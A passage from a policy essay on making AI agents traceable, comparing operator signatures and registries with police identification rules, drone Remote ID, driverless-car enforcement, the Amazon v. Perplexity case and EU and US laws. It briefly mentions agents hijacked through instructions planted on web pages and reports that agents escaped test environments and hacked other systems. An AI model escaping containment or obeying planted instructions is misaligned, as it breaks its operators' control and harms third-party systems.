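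Verifying malicious agents does more harm if the shop relaxes its other checks. Suppose these checks normally catch 80% of malicious agents, so 40 of the 200 get through. If the shop waives the checks for verified agents, 48 get through with the strict registry (the 10 with the mark and a fifth of the other 190). That may be acceptable because 5,880 honest customers avoid the checks. With the lax registry, 184 get through.

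In the phone data, the A grade was still informative overall, but much less so for calls from the worst signers, who gave an A to most of what they signed. A shop would therefore do better to look at who issued a mark and how agents with that issuer's mark have behaved than to treat all "verified" labels as equal.

### Blaming the wrong operator

When someone commits a crime while wearing an ICE jacket, real officers take some of the blame. The Center for American Progress' *State and Local Law Enforcement Do Not Hide Their Faces and Identities* quotes the FBI bulletin's warning that impersonation "damages trust between the local community and law enforcement officers". If an attacker takes over an operator's key or agent, the operator is in a worse position than those officers, because the evidence points to it by name.

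Suppose a thief steals the key of the company that runs Ana's agent and places 300 false orders. Every order's signature would lead to the company. The company could show that its log contains no such orders, and that an outside organisation holds fingerprints of that log from before the complaint. The model vendor's records might also contain no matching activity. But this evidence would not prove the company's innocence, because a dishonest company could have placed the orders from another computer.

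If an attacker has hijacked the agent instead, the log will contain the orders. The company then has to show that the instructions came from a web page, which it can do only if it kept a copy of what the agent read. Even then, the company may deserve some of the blame if it gave the agent more authority than the task needed.

Ana could also be blamed for what her agent does. When an agent works through her browser, a website can hardly distinguish its actions from hers, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation. If the agent buys something she didn't want, the shop may reasonably believe she bought it. She could also blame the agent for a purchase she made herself and regrets. Ramil and colleagues say that owners who deny responsibility for their agents are among the main threats to any identity system, so investigators cannot simply accept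 every claim of a stolen key.

There seems to be no public case so far of an operator being punished for what a copied or hijacked agent did. Registers of phone companies offer some evidence of how easily a register can point to the wrong party. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 entries from its database of phone companies, where a company must be listed to sign calls. The STI-GA compared the removed entries with its own register and found 52 possible matches. Some of these companies had another valid entry under the name of an owner or affiliate, and others quickly corrected their paperwork. By the end of 2025, seven faced losing their authorisation. If the STI-GA had acted on all 52 immediately, it could have cut off as many as 45 companies that it later had no reason to remove.

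A bad phone company can send many calls while its case is under review. The FCC has asked for comments on whether it should suspend companies immediately when there is evidence of egregious activity, and do a fuller review afterwards. That seems a reasonable model for agents too, if the suspension covers only the suspect key and not everything the operator runs. The operator could then continue with a new key while it contests the accusation.

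To contest a warning properly, the operator needs to see the signed requests and their times, and someone other than the accuser has to decide the appeal. A successful appeal also has to reach every website that received the warning, or the operator will remain blocked on sites it doesn't know about. Phone companies can already appeal to the FCC against losing their authorisation, but none had done so by May 2026. That may only be because the STI-GA rarely withdraws authorisation for reasons other than paperwork.

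Some people could be harmed by a low grade without being accused of anything. Convo, whose video relay service lets deaf people make phone calls, told the FCC that its users' calls may get only a C grade and that phone companies could block them or mark them as spam as a result. A hobbyist's agent with no company behind it could have the same trouble with shops that trust only verified operators. A right to contest a block should therefore cover low grades as well as accusations of wrongdoing.

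## Can an identification rule be enforced?

New York police officers have to show their shield numbers, and many wear cameras. The city's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) investigated the policing of the 2020 George Floyd protests and found that officers had obscured their shield numbers and failed to turn on cameras when required. According to the CCRB's *Annual Report 2023*, officers at the same protests had used unprovoked excessive force and surrounded protesters with no way out.

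So the identifier and the record both failed at the events where people most needed them. A police force could have excellent compliance on ordinary days and still fail at these events. Covering a number is also hard to punish, because a protester who wants to complain can't say which officer did it. Supervisors could check that numbers are visible before sending officers out, and be held responsible for the whole unit if any numbers are missing later.

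In one respect, a missing signature on an AI agent's request is easier to deal with than a police officer's covered number. A shop's software can detect the missing signature immediately and refuse the request, but a protester cannot refuse to deal with the officer.

### Can a state unmask federal agents?

In September 2025, California passed two laws in response to federal immigration raids. The No Secret Police Act banned most face coverings for local and federal officers but exempted state officers. As Judge Bennett describes it in *United States of America v. State of California* (2026), the No Vigilantes Act required officers out of uniform to display their agency and a name or badge number during planned arrests and crowd control. A wilful violation was a misdemeanour, but the law exempted undercover officers, tactical teams, emergencies and officers whose protective equipment prevented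 display.

The federal government said it would not comply, and it sued in November 2025. The Justice Department argued that the laws were unconstitutional and endangered officers, who it said already faced harassment and doxing.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Mask ban for federal agents | Identification rule for federal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | District court | Blocked | Allowed |
| 19 February | Appeals court | Still blocked | Blocked temporarily |
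| 22 April | Appeals court | Still blocked | Blocked during the appeal |
| 14 October | Appeals court | Still blocked | Blocked as probably unconstitutional |
| 17 November | District court | Blocked permanently | Blocked permanently |

In February, District Judge Christina Snyder found that federal agents could do their work without masks. She blocked California's mask ban only because it treated them worse than state officers, according to the Daily Journal's *California can't ban federal officers from wearing masks, judge says*. She let the identification rule stand because it applied to all officers. CalMatters reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the mask ban, called the ruling a huge win because it seemed to mean that the ban would stand if it covered all levels of police.

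The appeals court's reasoning leaves little room for that solution. Bennett wrote that Snyder was wrong to ask how much the identification rule interfered with federal work. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a state may not directly regulate federal operations, even if the burden is small and the state's own officers bear it too. According to Bloomberg Law's *California ICE Identification Law Draws Ninth Circuit Criticism* (2026), California had compared its rule to a speed limit, which binds federal agents like anyone else. Bennett accepted that states can apply general traffic rules to federal officers, but only because ordinary citizens drive too; the No Vigilantes Act applied only to law enforcement.

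The latest decision in the case is the permanent injunction issued in November (Velie 2026, *Judge bars California from unmasking ICE agents*). A federal judge also blocked New York's mask ban in August, but held that the state could forbid its local police to cooperate with federal immigration officers (Vielkind 2026, *Federal judge blocks New York’s ban on ICE agents wearing masks*). Another judge blocked Connecticut's law in November (Brown and Pazniokas 2026, *Federal judge blocks CT law that sought to regulate ICE agents*).

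McMorris (2026) points out in *Appeals Court Blocks ICE ID Requirement* that a person detained by a masked agent may therefore have no name or number to give a lawyer. Congress could change this, because the Supremacy Clause does not protect federal agencies from federal law. A defence law it passed in January 2021 already generally requires federal officers who help respond to a civil disturbance to display their agency and a name or other individual identifier. Fields (2026), in *The Anonymous Officer*, calls laws against masks ineffective and instead proposes remedies under the federal Constitution, which does bind federal agents.

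### What does it mean to reach someone?

California's defeat supports the idea that a rule binds only those whom its enforcer can reach. Any local officer could have found the federal agents on the streets of Los Angeles, but California lacked the legal authority to give them orders. The problem is often the reverse with AI agents, because a government may have authority over an operator without knowing who the operator is. New York City had authority over its police officers and knew where to find them, yet in 2024 its police department disciplined only 27% of those whom the complaint board found at fault. Enforcing a rule therefore takes legal authority over the people it covers, the ability to find them, and the will to act.

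The ruling could also limit state rules on AI agents. If a federal agency used agents to search public records, a state probably could not order the agency to make the agents identifiable. Bennett notes that states can impose many laws on federal contractors, so a state might have more success imposing the requirement on a company that ran the agents for the agency.

The law can sometimes encourage identification without requiring it. In Texas, assaulting a police officer carries two to twenty years in prison, while an ordinary assault carries at most one year. The heavier sentence applies only if the attacker knew that the victim was an officer, which jurors may infer from a uniform or badge. Draper (2025), in *Masq-or-Raid*, argues that masks, and criminals who imitate masked officers, give jurors more reason to doubt that the attacker knew. Officers in Texas therefore have a selfish reason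 to be recognisable. But this incentive is weakest for federal officers, who are at the centre of the dispute, because federal law punishes an assault on them even if the attacker didn't know they were officers. A defendant can still claim self-defence if the officer failed to identify himself.

Websites can use the same idea. An online shop can't order a foreign operator to sign its agent's requests, but it can give agents that sign their requests something that other agents don't get.

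### How do AI agents identify themselves now?

Most AI agents on the market do little to identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent products.

| Practice | Products (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No documented default of disclosing that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable user-agent string and IP addresses for websites to check | 7 |
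| Present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, from a home or local IP address | 6 |
| Sign their requests | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was the only product that signed its requests. These figures describe late 2025, and more operators may have started signing since then. They also count products, not traffic, so one popular agent could account for more traffic than the other 29. A product without documentation might still disclose that it is an AI. Even so, websites could not have relied on agents to identify themselves.

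This may not improve much, because agents increasingly work inside software that people already use. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) distinguishes agents that run in a cloud browser, which can sign their requests, from agents that operate the customer's own browser or phone. A website may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals from the second kind of agent as it would from the customer. Loosemore advises organisations to treat a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, but not as proof that a human clicked the button.

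### Amazon and the agent it could not recognise

Perplexity's Comet assistant is an agent of this kind. It works from screenshots of the browser on the customer's own computer, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*. Amazon sued over Comet partly because the assistant did not identify itself.

The district judge who granted the injunction in March found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the anti-hacking laws by continuing after Amazon sent it a cease-and-desist letter. She also ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Cooley reports that the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction because it held that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either the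 federal law or its California counterpart.

The judges also thought a ban would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court sent the lawsuit back to the district judge for further proceedings, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

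The Ninth Circuit vacated Amazon's injunction against Perplexity over its AI shopping agent, so a shop in the western states that the court covers can't count on anti-hacking law to make such agents identify themselves. If the customers are the ones who access the website, the shop might have to pursue its own customers, which few shops would want to do. But the court considered a preliminary injunction under two anti-hacking laws, and it noted limits to its holding, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026). Amazon may have other legal claims, and it can still try to block the assistant by technical means. Rijo (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

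### Electronic licence plates for drones

Drones are a useful precedent because, like AI agents, they act at a distance from their operators, and the United States already requires most of them to be identifiable in flight. Under the Remote ID rule, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in January 2021, a drone that has to be registered must broadcast an identifying radio signal while flying. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can receive it.

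| What the drone broadcasts | What it could tell a witness or the police |
|---|---|
| A serial number, or an identifier for one flight | Which drone it is |
| Its position, altitude and speed | Whether it is the drone overhead |
| The position of its controls | Where to find the operator |
| The time, and any emergency | When it was there, and whether it was in trouble |

An older drone can comply by using an add-on module, which broadcasts the take-off point instead of the position of the controls. The signal doesn't contain the operator's name. The FAA keeps the register that links a serial number to a person, so the public sees a pseudonym that the authorities can trace. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld the rule, rejecting a drone user's claim that it allowed unconstitutional searches. The judges reasoned that people who fly drones in the open generally can't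 expect their location to be private.

Drone operators were supposed to comply with the Remote ID rule by September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024, partly because add-on modules were hard to get. There seems to be no good national figure for compliance since then. Drones that do not broadcast are missing from the Remote ID data, so measuring compliance would require counting drones with radar or other sensors and comparing the totals.

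Police also used the signals less than one might expect. The Government Accountability Office (2024), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Drone Operations* that three years after the FAA published the rule, police agencies often knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. The FAA was working on a way to give them registration details quickly, but it had no plan or timetable for finishing it. An officer could therefore receive a drone's serial number and still have to wait to learn whose drone it was. A government that requires identifiers for AI agents should set up the lookup service, and train people to use it, before the requirement takes effect.

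The most promising feature of Remote ID is that it puts the work on manufacturers, who have had to build the broadcast into new drones since 2022. An ordinary buyer therefore complies without doing anything. The drones that still don't broadcast are mainly older or home-built ones and those whose users disable the signal. If the companies that supply agent software made signing the default, many operators would probably comply in the same way. But a signed web request has no physical link to its operator, whereas a drone has to be near the place where it causes trouble, and its broadcast leads to somebody nearby.

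### Delivery robots and driverless cars

Machines on the ground usually have simpler identifiers. In 2017, Virginia became the first US state to legalise delivery robots on pavements. It requires each robot to carry a marker with its own number and the owner's name and contact details. A pedestrian hit by a robot can read the marker without an app. Other states have similar laws.

Driverless cars have ordinary licence plates, but for a while these did not help police much with traffic offences. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn. They knew which car it was and who ran it, but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to.

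Since July 2026, a California law has let police send a notice of noncompliance to a driverless car's manufacturer, which has to report it to the state's motor vehicle department. The notice is not a fine, but that department also issues the permits that companies need to run driverless cars. Before this, there was no rule about who answers for the car, and adding another identifying number to it would not have helped.

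### Which laws cover AI agents?

No general law in the EU or the United States seems to require an AI agent to show websites a lasting identifier. Existing transparency laws are mostly meant to stop people from mistaking a machine for a human.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The fine for a violation can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An agent that phones a restaurant would have to say that it is an AI. The price monitor that jammed a shop's website dealt only with the shop's computers, so this duty would probably not have applied to it. Article 50 doesn't require an agent to name its operator, and the Act's separate logging duties don't apply yet.

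American state laws have similar gaps. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must say so if someone clearly asks. Maine passed a law in 2025 against using chatbots in trade in a way that might make a reasonable consumer think they are human. A shop could learn from such a disclosure that it is dealing with an AI, but not whose AI it is.

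China goes further in identifying companies. Since September 2025, its rules have required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. These include hidden data in the file giving the service provider's name or code. The labels cover content, not actions such as filling a shopping basket. The planned mandatory codes for agents would come closer to a general identification rule.

The European Commission has stronger powers over companies that make general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate their models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine them. According to Reuters (December 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as in the Hugging Face attack.

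The Commission has jurisdiction over these American companies because they sell in Europe, but it may lack authority over the acts in question. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web (October 2026). The investigations would concern how the companies contain and test their models, so they would not settle whether agents need identifiers.

### Comparing the levers

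A government that wants agents to be traceable could put duties on model vendors, make operators liable, encourage websites to refuse unsigned agents, or require registration.

| Lever | Whom it reaches best | Who can escape | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on model vendors | Everyone who uses a hosted model | Operators who run their own model | Vendors collect more data about their customers |
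| Liability for operators | Known companies with money | Anonymous, insolvent or distant operators | Victims have to sue, and prove who did it |
| Refusing unsigned agents | Agents that a website can recognise | Agents that look like ordinary customers | Honest newcomers lose access |
| State registration | Companies and residents of that state | Foreigners and people who ignore the rule | A central list of people and their agents |

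It is most efficient to put a legal duty on vendors, because a few companies host the models behind many agents. A law could require them to verify business customers, keep logs for a set period and search those logs when an authorised party reports a harmful agent. Without such a law, the canary method depends on vendors agreeing to search their logs. But vendors should not have to judge every complaint about their customers, because they might then suspend anyone who is complained about.

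One advantage of liability is that legislators don't need to choose a technical standard. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. New EU product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let people claim compensation without proving negligence, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. A shop that lost a day's sales to a badly configured price monitor would need another legal basis for its claim.

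Refusing unsigned agents is the fastest way to enforce an identification rule, and it works against operators in any country. Loosemore's rule for agents that ask to do something on a user's behalf is "No signature, no entry." But refusal can encourage operators to disguise their agents. If websites block agents that declare themselves, as about one in five did in the cloaking study, an operator has a good reason to move its agent into the customer's own browser and not declare it. A website that demands signatures should therefore treat signed agents better than unknown visitors, for instance by letting them make more requests per minute.

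Loosemore also recommends safeguards on the act itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These work even when the website cannot tell whether a request comes from a person or an agent. They would not have stopped the flood of baskets, but a limit on baskets per account or address might have.

Registration makes most sense for a small number of risky uses. A register of every shopping assistant would be expensive and quickly out of date, since operators create and delete agents in seconds. It would also hold a lot of information about ordinary people. The drone register works better partly because a drone is an object that people buy and keep.

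On balance, duties for vendors and liability for operators look like the best legal basis, with websites deciding when to ask for a signature. Registration could be added for some agents, such as those that handle other people's money. No direct evidence yet shows how well any of these measures would work for agents.

### Self-hosted models and foreign operators

The obvious objection is that the worst operators will run an open model on their own computers and sign nothing. A high compliance rate could hide this. Suppose careless operators run 95% of the agents that cause damage, but the other 5%, whose operators intend harm, cause half of it. If 98% of the careless operators comply and none of the others do, then

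compliance = 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 93%

share of the damage covered = 0.50 × 0.98 = 49%

These numbers are invented, but they show why counting registered agents would be a poor measure of success. Even the 49% measures only traceable damage, not how much damage the rule would prevent.

One reply is that careless operators are worth reaching too. The price monitor's operator had no reason to hide, and an identifier would have let the shop contact the operator within minutes. Another is that self-hosting removes only the model vendor. The agent still needs an internet connection and often a rented server, an account on the website or a way to pay. MJ Rathbun could switch between vendors, but it needed a GitHub account to submit code. The companies that provide these services can keep records and cut off an abuser. The second reply is weaker against criminals who use stolen accounts and hijacked computers,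 and ordinary security is probably still the best protection against them.

A government could ban open models that do not carry an identifying label, but the ban would be very hard to enforce. Anyone who has a model's files can change the software around them and remove the label, much as someone can build a drone without a transmitter. The ban would mostly burden the researchers and hobbyists who obey it.

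A court may rule against a foreign operator but be unable to make it pay. Governments often deal with this by making a local company responsible. Under the new EU liability rules, someone injured by a defective product from outside the EU can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. An agent that anyone can use over the internet may have no importer or representative there. Phone companies give the lowest grade to foreign calls they pass on when they don't know the caller, and websites could similarly give unknown foreign agents less access. That would be unfair to many honest operators abroad, so they should be able to earn more access by signing their requests and behaving well.

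### Will large firms decide which agents get in?

A shop can use signatures to decide which agents to admit, but it can also use them to keep out competitors. According to Jones Day, Perplexity argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising. Amazon could reply that it is responsible for its customers' accounts and needs to know what software is using them. Both companies may be right. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and two civil-liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws.

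Small operators could lose access even if nobody intends to exclude them. A large AI company can persuade thousands of websites, or the few firms that filter traffic for them, to put its agents on a list of approved visitors, but a student with a new agent can't. If approval also required an audit or a registration fee, the student might give up over a cost the large company would hardly notice.

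An open standard solves part of this problem. With Web Bot Auth, the student can publish a key without asking permission, and the signature is as valid as Google's. But a website could still ignore every address it doesn't know. Regulators could require dominant platforms to publish their conditions for admitting agents and apply the same conditions to their own agents. Regulators would still have to decide whether a security reason for excluding a rival was genuine, which is difficult for an outsider.

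A website could also let new operators build a reputation gradually, with low limits that rise after weeks of good behaviour. An attacker might respond by opening a thousand new addresses and using the low limit of each. To prevent this, the website could make all newcomers share one limit, such as 500 requests per minute. A flood from a thousand new addresses would then use up that limit, but the website would keep working for everyone else. Honest newcomers would have to wait until the flood ended, so they would still get worse service than the agents of large firms.
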